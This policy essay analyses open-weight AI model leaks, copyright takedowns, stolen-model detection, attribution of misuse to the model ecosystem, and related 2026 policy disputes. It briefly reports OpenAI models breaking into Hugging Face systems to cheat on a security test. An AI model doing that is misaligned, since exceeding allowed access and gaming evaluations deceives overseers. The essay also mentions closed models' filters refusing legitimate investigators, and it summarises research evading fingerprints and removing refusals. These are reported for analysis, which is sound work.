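It is doubtful whether copyright covers model weights. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court held that copyright requires some creativity, however much work went into the material. US copyright also requires a human author. People choose a model's architecture and training data, and those choices may be creative, but an algorithm sets each weight. A developer could reply that weights are a kind of computer program, which the copyright statute defines as instructions used "directly or indirectly" to produce a result. An opponent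 could answer that nobody wrote these instructions, and that copyright excludes methods of operation anyway.

Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, conclude that model weights are largely not copyrightable in the US. That seems the better reading of the law, though a judge could disagree. British law may protect developers better, because copyright there covers some computer-generated works and the author is whoever arranged for their creation.

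A doubtful copyright claim can still get a file removed, because a site that receives a takedown notice has little reason to take on legal risk to keep one stranger's file online. To object, the uploader must give a name and address and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, which few people who post stolen weights will do. Meta's takedowns of LLaMA in 2023 succeeded without a court considering whether Meta owned a copyright in the weights.

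### The Claude Code takedowns

The largest recent takedown campaign concerned a program, not a model. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its AI tool for programmers. Trend Micro, a security company, traces the leak to a packaging error that exposed about 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files. Thousands of GitHub repositories had copies within hours.

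Anthropic sent GitHub copyright notices, and GitHub acted against the whole network of copies ("forks"), as it had with the LLaMA download script in 2023. This network contained more than 8,100 repositories. PiunikaWeb (2026) explains that GitHub acted against all of them because the network had more than 100 members and Anthropic claimed that most of them infringed as much as the original. Some of the repositories belonged to people who had only copied material that Anthropic had published on purpose. Anthropic then withdrew the claim for all but one repository and 96 forks, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*.

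In the takedown campaign, GitHub disabled 8,100 repositories as a group. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, and heise online's *Claude Code Leak* both count these as 8,100 takedown requests. The final claim covered about 1.2% of the repositories, and many of the rest were presumably never copies of the leaked code.

Nobody seems to have counted the copies that survived. The website corsummit, summarising a report by the news site Decrypt, says that copies appeared on decentralised code-hosting platforms within minutes of the takedowns. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reports that a programmer used AI to rewrite the code in other languages. corsummit identifies the programmer as Sigrid Jin. Its claim that the rewrite avoids copyright completely is too confident, because a rewrite can infringe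 if it closely follows the original's structure. In a proper "clean-room" rewrite, the people who read the old code only describe what it does, and others write the new code from that description.

Weights can't be rewritten in this way. The nearest equivalent is to train another model on the leaked model's answers, which transfers only part of its ability. A copyright notice for the leaked file would hardly apply to a fine-tuner's adapter, which contains extra weights but none of the leaked ones. Using someone's secret to make the adapter could still be misappropriation.

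There seems to have been no campaign of similar size against leaked weights in 2025 or 2026, so the Claude Code case is only a rough guide. Anyone can store a folder of source code and copy it in seconds, but a 1.56 TB upload, the size of Kimi K3, takes longer to repeat after each removal, and fewer people have the space to keep one.

### Recognising a stolen model

A developer can't send a notice or sue until it knows where its model is. If someone posts the complete weights under a new name, the developer can compare them with the original fairly easily, because fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly. Researchers have also developed fingerprints based on the directions of the weights or the model's internal activity, and these usually survive fine-tuning. Checking them requires access to the suspect model's weights, which a company that sells only the model's answers won't hand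 over without a court order.

A planted trigger is a secret phrase that the model has learned to answer oddly, and it can be tested by querying the model, without access to its weights. Xu and colleagues, in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), planted such triggers with a small amount of training and found that they survived ordinary fine-tuning on other data.

A developer can also plant several triggers. If each of 20 triggers independently had a 20% chance of surviving further training, at least one would survive nearly 99% of the time (1 − 0.8²⁰). But their chances probably aren't independent, since training that erases one trigger may well erase the others. A host can also filter out strange replies, and every phrase the developer tries may end up in the host's logs.

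Most tests of these methods assume that nobody is trying to defeat them. Nasery and colleagues, in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), attacked ten published schemes as a dishonest host might, and evaded all of them while keeping the model useful. Later schemes may do better, but failing to find a fingerprint doesn't prove that a suspect isn't using the model.

Watermarks, which are statistical patterns in a model's choice of words, usually come from the serving software, so a thief's copy lacks them. A developer can also train the pattern into the weights, but *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu et al., 2024) found that fine-tuning the model on ordinary text tends to remove it.

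Unusual knowledge can sometimes reveal that a model was copied. In 2024 the Chinese developers of MiniCPM, an open model, noticed that Llama3-V, a model by a small American team, could read ancient characters from a collection of bamboo slips. The MiniCPM team had scanned and labelled those slips and hadn't published the data. The two models also made the same mistakes. Llama3-V's makers apologised and withdrew it.

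Similarities between weights don't always settle whether one model was built from another. In 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Huawei denied having built on another company's model. Within about a day, an anonymous author who claimed to belong to the Pangu team alleged on GitHub that the team had reused Qwen models. In a lawsuit, a judge could have ordered Huawei to produce its training records, which would be much better evidence than a correlation or an anonymous post.

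All of these methods require the developer to have the suspect model's weights or be able to query it, so the developer can't use them on a stolen model that the thief keeps on private machines.

### Who has something to lose

Model registries and code-hosting sites have known owners and complaint procedures, so a developer can get a file removed in days. Cloud companies can close the account of a customer who runs stolen weights, but they don't normally inspect what customers run, so they first have to find out. A payment company can cut off a host's income without removing any files.

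Employers have reason to keep leaked weights off their machines even if no one ever sues. Under the DTSA, a company can be liable for knowingly benefiting from a stolen secret, and an engineer's message about testing the model would be evidence that it knew. Researchers who publish a paper on a leaked model put on record, under their own names, that they had a copy. Some would publish anyway, particularly on safety, but a university lawyer would probably object.

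Foreign companies aren't necessarily safe from US lawsuits. In *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024), a US appeals court let Motorola recover profits that the Chinese radio maker Hytera had earned around the world with stolen source code, because Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows. A foreign host that advertised a stolen model to Americans might face the same argument, though a company with no American assets could refuse to pay.

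File-sharing networks have no operator to notify, but their users are less anonymous than they may think. People who share a file over BitTorrent can see each other's internet addresses, and film companies have used those addresses to find and sue users. Suing thousands of hobbyists over a model would be expensive, though, and users who hide their addresses are hard to trace. States face even less legal risk. American prosecutors can charge a foreign official who steals weights, but the charges mostly serve as publicity unless the official travels to a country that will extradite them.

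Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point when he objected to banning Chinese open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* quotes him as saying that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He says a ban would protect his company from competition, which gives his objection some weight. Stolen weights are a different case because an ecosystem depends on legitimate businesses, even when the criminal who eventually uses the model isn't one.

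### Kimi K3 and the American clouds

Companies may also avoid a model that is legal. On 22 July 2026, five days before Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights, the White House official Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model by training K3 on its answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctions, according to *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* (Chiacu, Sanders and Rozen). Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation. Nobody claimed that K3 contained stolen weights, and downloading it remained lawful.

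Amazon, Microsoft and Google reportedly didn't offer K3 at its release, which is largely correct for services they run themselves. But by 30 July, almost immediately after the release, Microsoft's customers could use the model through the company's Foundry platform, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Fireworks ran the model, and Microsoft handled the billing. Microsoft was more closely involved with an earlier Moonshot model, which its *Kimi-K2.7-Code* lists as "Secure and managed by Microsoft".

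Amazon had been selling access to an older Kimi model since February, along with models from four other Chinese developers, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). Amazon added K3 to the same service, Bedrock, on 18 September, evidently without trying to hide it. Báo Mới's *Amazon Bedrock của AWS chính thức tích hợp mô hình Kimi K3* reports that K3 was available in every region where Bedrock operates, and was the first open-weight model there to let customers control the caching of repeated input.

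It is less clear whether Google now offers a managed K3. On 21 October Google Cloud retired its managed version of Kimi K2 Thinking, but this looks routine, since it retired models from OpenAI and Meta on the same day. It also pointed customers to instructions for running the retired models themselves.

| Company | Access to K3 at or near release | By late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | through Fireworks, within three days | still listed as run by Fireworks |
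| Amazon | no managed service | managed service since 18 September |
| Google | instructions for rented machines | managed service not confirmed |

Stigma could explain Amazon's 53-day delay, but negotiations over money explain it at least as well. K3's licence requires large hosts to make an agreement with Moonshot, which wanted up to 30% of their revenue from the model. *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (China Money Network, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that the talks with all three companies were still at an early stage in late August. The accusation may have made the companies slower to negotiate, but Amazon still reached a revenue-sharing deal, according to a September report, *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026).

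A short delay can still matter. According to Deutscher's *Moonshot AI launches new flagship Kim K3.1 Pro model with 3T parameters* (2026), Moonshot launched K3's successor in late October. Amazon had no managed version of K3 for about 60% of the time between the release of K3's weights and that launch. Its customers could still use smaller hosts or run K3 themselves on rented machines, using instructions such as those in HKU SPACE's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS*.

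### Stigma without a legal threat

Two earlier cases show the effect of stigma apart from law more clearly than K3 does. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from a notoriously abusive 4chan board and uploaded the result, GPT-4chan, to Hugging Face. Researchers objected, and the site disabled downloads, although no law required it to.

The other case is Civitai, a site where people share image models. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned models made to imitate real people. Its card processor dropped it that month anyway, over sexual content. Payment companies had changed the site's rules without a court order, but 404 Media reported in July that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

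Work can therefore carry stigma even when it is legal. Doubtful legality doesn't always bring stigma, since hobbyists worked openly on LLaMA and Miqu in 2023 and 2024, and some asked Mistral's chief executive for better copies. The effect of stigma seems to depend on whether the people who could do the work disapprove of it or rely on someone who does. A hobbyist with a gaming computer relies on almost nobody, while a hosting company needs banks, chip suppliers and customers with compliance departments.

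### What the law suppresses and what it moves elsewhere

For a leaked frontier model in 2026, the likely effects depend on the kind of work and the size of the model. The table is inferred from these cases and assumes that the developer keeps objecting.

| Work on the leaked model | Around 30 billion parameters | Trillions of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing the file | moves to torrents and foreign sites | moves too, but fewer people keep copies |
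| Compression and refusal removal | moves to anonymous accounts | mostly suppressed |
| Support in major serving engines | little needed if the design is familiar | mostly suppressed |
| Kernels from chip makers | suppressed, but seldom missed | suppressed |
| Paid hosting | moves to small or foreign hosts | suppressed where the developer can sue |
| Products from established companies | suppressed | suppressed |
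| Published research | reduced | reduced |

The law limits a model's spread most when the work involved requires a company, as nearly all of it does for a very large model. For a small model, the law mainly removes the convenient sources. That could still reduce the number of users considerably, since many people get their models from a single program's menu and may never look for a torrent.

A host in a country that ignored the developer's complaints could reverse much of the suppression of a giant model's spread, but only if it had enough machines. The user who ran K3 on 16 H200s could serve 54 requests at once. At that rate, serving 5,000 simultaneous requests would take nearly 1,500 H200s, which would cost about $48 million at early 2025 prices. A professional host would need fewer, perhaps far fewer, but it would still have to buy restricted American chips for a business that American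 courts and sanctions officials would have good reason to pursue.

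## How much of the spread the ecosystem explains

Suppose that a year after a developer publishes a model, 1,000 actors can use it to do some particular harm. Some needed only the weights, while the others needed somebody's compressed copy, guide or hosting service. Nobody has counted either group for a real model, but even people who agree on the numbers can disagree widely about how much of the spread to blame on the ecosystem.

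### Dividing up 1,000 users

Let x be the number of actors who could use the public weights without anyone else's work on that model, and y the number who can use them with it. The ecosystem's share is then

*counterfactual share = (y − x) ÷ y*

The share is "counterfactual" because it compares the real world with one where the weights are public but nobody shares any work on them. With invented figures of x = 20 users without that sharing and y = 1,000 with it, the ecosystem adds 980 users, or 98% of the 1,000.

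Anyone can download general-purpose tools such as vLLM and llama.cpp, so the 20 still have them. Better tools therefore reduce the ecosystem's share. If a new program for removing refusals raised x from 20 to 200 and y stayed at 1,000, the share would fall from 98% to 80%, even though nobody had lost access.

The same reasoning that attributes 98% of the users to the ecosystem attributes 100% to the weights, because nobody could use the model without them. The two shares add up to 198%, so the weights' share isn't the 2% left over from the ecosystem's. Shares calculated this way total more than 100% whenever a result depends on two things at once.

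A Shapley split, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, avoids this double counting. It adds the causes one at a time and takes each cause's average contribution over all possible orders, as *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) sets out. With two causes there are only two orders:

| Order | Users added by the weights | Users added by the ecosystem |
|---|---|---|
| Weights first | 20 | 980 |
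| Ecosystem first | 1,000 | 0 |
| Average | 510 | 490 |

The ecosystem adds nothing when it is added first, because a guide or an adapter is useless to people who can't get the model. Averaged over both orders, it adds 490 users, or 49% of the total. The two shares now add up to 100%, a property that *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value* (2022) calls efficiency.

One objection to the 49% is that half of the calculation uses an order that can't happen, since nobody can fine-tune a model before its weights exist. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) compares the Shapley method with one that follows a fixed causal order, which here would put the weights first and give 98% again. But the two figures measure different things. The 98% is the proportion of users who would be lost if all the shared work disappeared, so it is also the largest reduction that a policy against the ecosystem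 could achieve. The 49% comes from dividing responsibility between the weights and the shared work, which were both necessary, and it doesn't predict what would happen if either were missing.

### Counting harm instead of users

Both figures count every actor equally, whether a state's hacking unit or a teenager. Suppose instead that each of the 20 can do 100 times as much harm as any of the other 980. The 20 then account for 2,000 units of harm and the others for 980, so the ecosystem's counterfactual share is 980 ÷ 2,980, or about 33%. The table shows the share for other ratios, again with invented figures.

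| Harm by each of the 20, relative to each of the others | Ecosystem's counterfactual share | Ecosystem's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 49% |
| 10 | 83% | 42% |
| 49 | 50% | 25% |
| 100 | 33% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 2% |

The real ratio is unknown and surely depends on the harm. It may be low for fraud, where thousands of small operators can together cause large losses, and very high for an attack on a power grid.

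These figures also leave out what the 20 capable groups gain from shared work, which is at least the time they would have spent finding the right settings. If other people's fixes made each of the 20 a quarter more effective, the total at a ratio of 100 would rise to 3,480 units and the ecosystem's share to about 43%.

Real data put only loose limits on how much of the spread the ecosystem explains. Redistributors supplied about 38% of the early downloads of the five most popular gpt-oss files, so their conversions added at most that share of those downloads. But downloads aren't the same as users, and the figure leaves out hosting and every other kind of shared work, so the ecosystem's full share could be well above 38%.

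### From one secret holder to many

Comparing secret theft directly with a popular release doesn't separate the effect of wider access from the effect of shared work. In the invented example, a thief who keeps the weights is one of the 20 capable actors. Publishing the weights gives the other 19 the capability, and shared work then extends it to everyone else.

| | Users | Harm, at a ratio of 100 |
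|---|---|---|
| One secret holder | 1 | 100 |
| Public weights, no shared work | 20 | 2,000 |
| Public weights and shared work | 1,000 | 2,980 |

Between the first and last rows, the number of users rises by 999. Wider access alone adds 19 of them, and the ecosystem adds the other 980. Harm rises by 2,880 units, of which 1,900 come from letting other capable actors have the file and 980 from the ecosystem's shared work. Attributing the whole increase to the ecosystem would therefore be nearly right for users but would overstate its harm almost threefold.

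The extra step also exposes a weakness in the Shapley method. Its percentages depend on which causes are listed, so they mean little without that list. If we count the weights leaving the developer, their publication and the shared work as three causes, each gets about a third of the 1,000 users. The ecosystem's share then falls from 49% to 33%, even though the facts are the same.

### Marginal risk

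Some of the 1,000 might have been able to do the same harm without the release. Researchers allow for this by estimating marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as how much open models add to the risk of deliberate misuse from closed models or older technologies such as web search.

Kapoor and colleagues use six steps to assess how much risk open models add. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of what open models add, asks how easily society could defend against the addition, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six don't establish on their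 own that open models increased the risk, though they aren't necessarily wrong.

In their two worked examples, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. They rated the risk from software flaw searches low because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. That judgement dates from February 2024, when they knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used an open model for such searches. It needs revisiting now that UK AISI and CAISI have seen Kimi K3 complete a simulated network attack, though only once.

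The US government took a similar approach. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

1. The risk is greater when a model's weights are public than when they aren't.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technologies, including smaller AI models.
3. It comes on top of the risk from weights that are already public.

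NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to determine whether restrictions on open weights were warranted, or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. It also warned that releasing an unsafe system isn't wise just because equally unsafe ones already exist.

Counting only marginal risk changes the amount of spread attributed to a release more than it changes the ecosystem's share of that spread. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 users, including 10 of the capable 20, could have got equivalent help from a closed model or an older open one. Of the remaining 400 users, 10 would have managed alone, so the ecosystem's share is 97.5%, almost the same as before. But the spread attributable to this release has fallen by 60%. A high ecosystem share is therefore not evidence that a release was dangerous.

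Tse and colleagues point out a well-known gap in this approach: each release may look acceptable while the total risk grows substantially. If 20 releases in a row each raised the total risk by 5%, it would end up at 2.7 times its starting level. Kapoor and colleagues also say their framework can't determine whether a model should be released, because it doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits or cover risks that nobody has thought of.

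Neither they nor NTIA try to separate what the weights add from what other people's work adds. Their "marginal" risk of an open model includes both.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

The main public dispute of 2026 doesn't separate them either. In July, US officials were reportedly considering whether to ban American companies from using Chinese open models. Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, opposed a ban in his first post on X and shared an open letter with it.

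Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) asks policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models. It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It responds that defenders need models about as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can also fail or be broken into.

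Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories in early August, and EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) gives Microsoft's count as more than 270. Google and OpenAI signed, though both also sell closed models. Much of the ecosystem also signed, including Hugging Face, Ollama, LM Studio, Unsloth, Together AI, Fireworks, Inferact and Venice. These companies would lose business if governments restricted open-weight models, but they also know more than almost anyone about how people use those models.

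Anthropic didn't sign the letter, and three days after the letter's date it published a reply by Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He worries most that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the US has. He considers it irrelevant whether those models are open, and thinks the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for China's army and security ministry.

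His second concern is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, where he thinks open models may carry more risk than closed ones. He supports tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. He agrees with much of the letter, but he does not agree that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

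A state that trains its own model doesn't need anyone else's weights, so it isn't among the 20 or the 1,000. For that reason, it would be inaccurate to say Amodei argues that access to weights matters most. Calling the letter a defence of the ecosystem would also be inaccurate, because it praises the many people who examine and improve open models but doesn't estimate how much their work adds to attack or defence.

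The programmer known as antirez replied to Amodei that the real risk is leaks. He wrote that a closed model is only a few terabytes of data, so one person with access and bad intentions could create the same situation as an open model. That is right if the person posts the file publicly, but if they keep it or pass it to one government, the result is closer to the first row of the table of secret and public holders. On marginal risk, he argued that developers test open models before releasing them, and that by then people have already had paid access to similar models for some time.

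### Which users matter most

The argument that access matters most depends on a few very capable actors. A state with engineers and accelerators needs little help from volunteers, as the comparison of a state, a criminal group and an insider suggested, so suppressing the ecosystem would hardly affect it. If such actors can do far more harm than everyone else combined, most of the damage comes from giving them access to the model file.

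But these actors also tend to have the best alternatives. A state may have its own models or pay for someone else's. OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted state-affiliated groups using ChatGPT for cyber operations, and NTIA took this as a sign that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available. Public weights add a lot to a capable state only if the model is better than anything else the state can use, or if the state needs a model that no outside company can monitor.

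The argument for the ecosystem's importance is that far more people can't modify a model themselves than can. Tse and colleagues divide users into four tiers: ordinary users who run what they find, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to a model developer's. They argue that the interaction between tiers matters more than any one tier, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users. 10a Labs' finding that applications follow ease of installation is weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

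The best evidence for this view comes from image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Kapoor and colleagues describe how people fine-tune open models to produce sexual images of a particular person, and note that non-experts find such a model much easier to use than Photoshop. Many of the underlying models run on a phone or a laptop, so few people lack the hardware, and their ability to make these images depends mostly on having a ready-made derivative.

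It is less clear how far this applies to other harms. Someone can do harm with an abusive image model within hours of downloading it, but a person who downloads a language model with its refusals removed still has to break into a network or produce a pathogen, and the model may not be good enough for them to succeed. Ordinary misusers of the largest language models also need someone to host the model, so nearly all of the ecosystem's contribution would have to come from hosting.

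A third view is that the split is artificial, because a developer can't publish weights and keep other people from working on them. Tse and colleagues write that one release exposes a model to every tier at once, and that the developer can't admit some actors and exclude others. A developer deciding whether to publish should therefore count all 1,000 users, not just the 20. After publication, though, a host or a registry such as Hugging Face can still affect only the part of the spread that depends on shared work.

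The two can also be separated in practice, because uptake varies widely between models, as the gap in downloads between Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 suggests.

### Defenders use the same models

Most of the 980 people the ecosystem adds probably mean no harm, and some protect others. In July 2026 Hugging Face investigated a break-in by autonomous AI agents that had carried out many thousands of actions. OpenAI later said that its own models had broken in to look for information that would let them cheat on a security test.

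According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the investigators first sent the attackers' commands to leading closed models, but safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused. Hugging Face then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, rather than the days it would normally have expected. None of the attackers' data, or the stolen credentials in it, left the company's systems.

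This is one case, from a company whose business depends on open models. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A developer of closed models could give vetted investigators access to an unfiltered version, though antirez complains that volunteers who maintain open-source software miss out if they aren't in such a programme.

The case is also stronger evidence for the value of public weights than for that of the ecosystem. Hugging Face has the machines and engineers to run a large model, so it would probably be among the 20. Smaller companies would depend on shared work. A reader commenting on Hugging Face's post asked whether a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model would be good enough for companies without a large server. Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four "sparks", presumably NVIDIA's small desktop machines, but gave no test results.

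Safety researchers depend on open weights too. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek R1 let outsiders study a model close to the frontier. Researchers test what a determined user could get from a model by using the same fine-tuning and editing methods as people who remove refusals. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers run such tests before a release, because testing a model with its refusals intact gives only a lower limit on its worst behaviour. They cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between intact models and those with refusals removed widens as models get larger.

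NTIA adds that companies can adapt an open model to detect attacks without sending sensitive data to anyone else. It also cautions that many developers do their most effective cyber defence work internally, so the public part of the defensive effort may be smaller than it looks.

Whether the ecosystem does more good than harm depends on what attackers and defenders can each do with a model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of the 980 extra users mean harm and 400 work on defence. The ecosystem then does net good if the average defender prevents more than an eighth of the harm that the average attacker causes. That seems achievable in computer security, where a defender who finds a flaw first can get it fixed for everyone.

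Biology may be different. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Giving a good model to another thousand defenders might hardly shorten that, since trials and manufacturing cause much of the delay. He thinks testing before release should settle such questions, though tests can measure how much a model would help an attacker much more easily than how fast a country could respond.

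### Policies on weights and policies on the ecosystem

| Measure | Acts on | Whom it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and staged release | weights | everyone, until the full release |
| Filtering the training data | weights | anyone with a copy, including a thief |
| China's draft export controls | weights | foreign users of the largest Chinese models |
| Controls on chips | machines | states and companies short of accelerators |
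| Removing harmful derivatives | ecosystem | people who can't make their own |
| Duties for hosts | ecosystem | people who can't run the model |

Measures that act on weights can in principle affect all 1,000 users, but most have to come before publication. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which a developer would publish a model's weights only if it had credible evidence that it could manage the risks. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI co-wrote, say that Z.AI similarly staged the release of GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested it first, wider access followed, and the weights came out only after the safety evaluations. Staging gives defenders a head start but doesn't limit what people can do with the weights later, and one company already sells access to an uncensored GLM-5.3.

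Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has a longer-lasting effect, though it doesn't always work. Casper and colleagues report good results when developers filter out whole scientific fields, but one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. They also doubt that filtering can separate offensive hacking skills from defensive ones. Tse and colleagues point out that a user can still give a filtered model the missing information in a document or through a search tool.

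China may soon restrict weights on a larger scale. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes draft rules on 23 AI technologies, open for consultation until 15 November. The reported thresholds include two trillion parameters, which K3 exceeds. The rules would not cover access through websites, apps and developer services. If the final version blocked public releases above that size, foreigners could still use such a model through its Chinese developer, but no one abroad could host it, remove its safeguards or adapt it. The rules would have little effect on K3 because other people already have its weights.

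Amodei wants chip controls, which restrict hardware rather than weights or the ecosystem, mainly to stop China from training stronger models. But a shortage of chips would also limit how widely a state could use a model it had downloaded or stolen.

Kapoor and colleagues think it is generally infeasible to contain image models that are already public, but that a crackdown on derivatives made to generate sexual images of real people is feasible and warranted. This may be the clearest case for acting on the ecosystem alone, because the target is narrow and defenders have little use for such derivatives. A general restriction on compressed copies would stop some criminals, but it would also hinder small companies that want to use those copies to investigate break-ins.

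Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model is published if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Hosting looks like one of the few chokepoints available for the largest models. Even a perfect policy of this kind could leave much of the harm in place. In the invented example, ending all shared work would leave only 20 of the 1,000 users, but those 20 would still do two-thirds of the original harm if each could do 100 times as much harm as any other user.

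Some proposals would deliberately enlarge the ecosystem. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes letting leading US labs cooperate on security without breaking competition law. In return, the labs would release capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The proposal relies on competition between hosts to keep prices close to the cost of computing. Because the scheme is meant to make the models cheap and easy to get, any control over misuse would have to come mostly from the evaluations.

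The ecosystem can also affect whether a safeguard in the weights holds. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that people with the skill to fine-tune a model can often reverse changes meant to make it resist harmful modification. If only the 20 have that skill, the safeguard still works against the other 980 until one of the 20 publishes a copy without it. If each independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). A registry that removed the copy quickly could do more good than usual, because few people would be able to make another.
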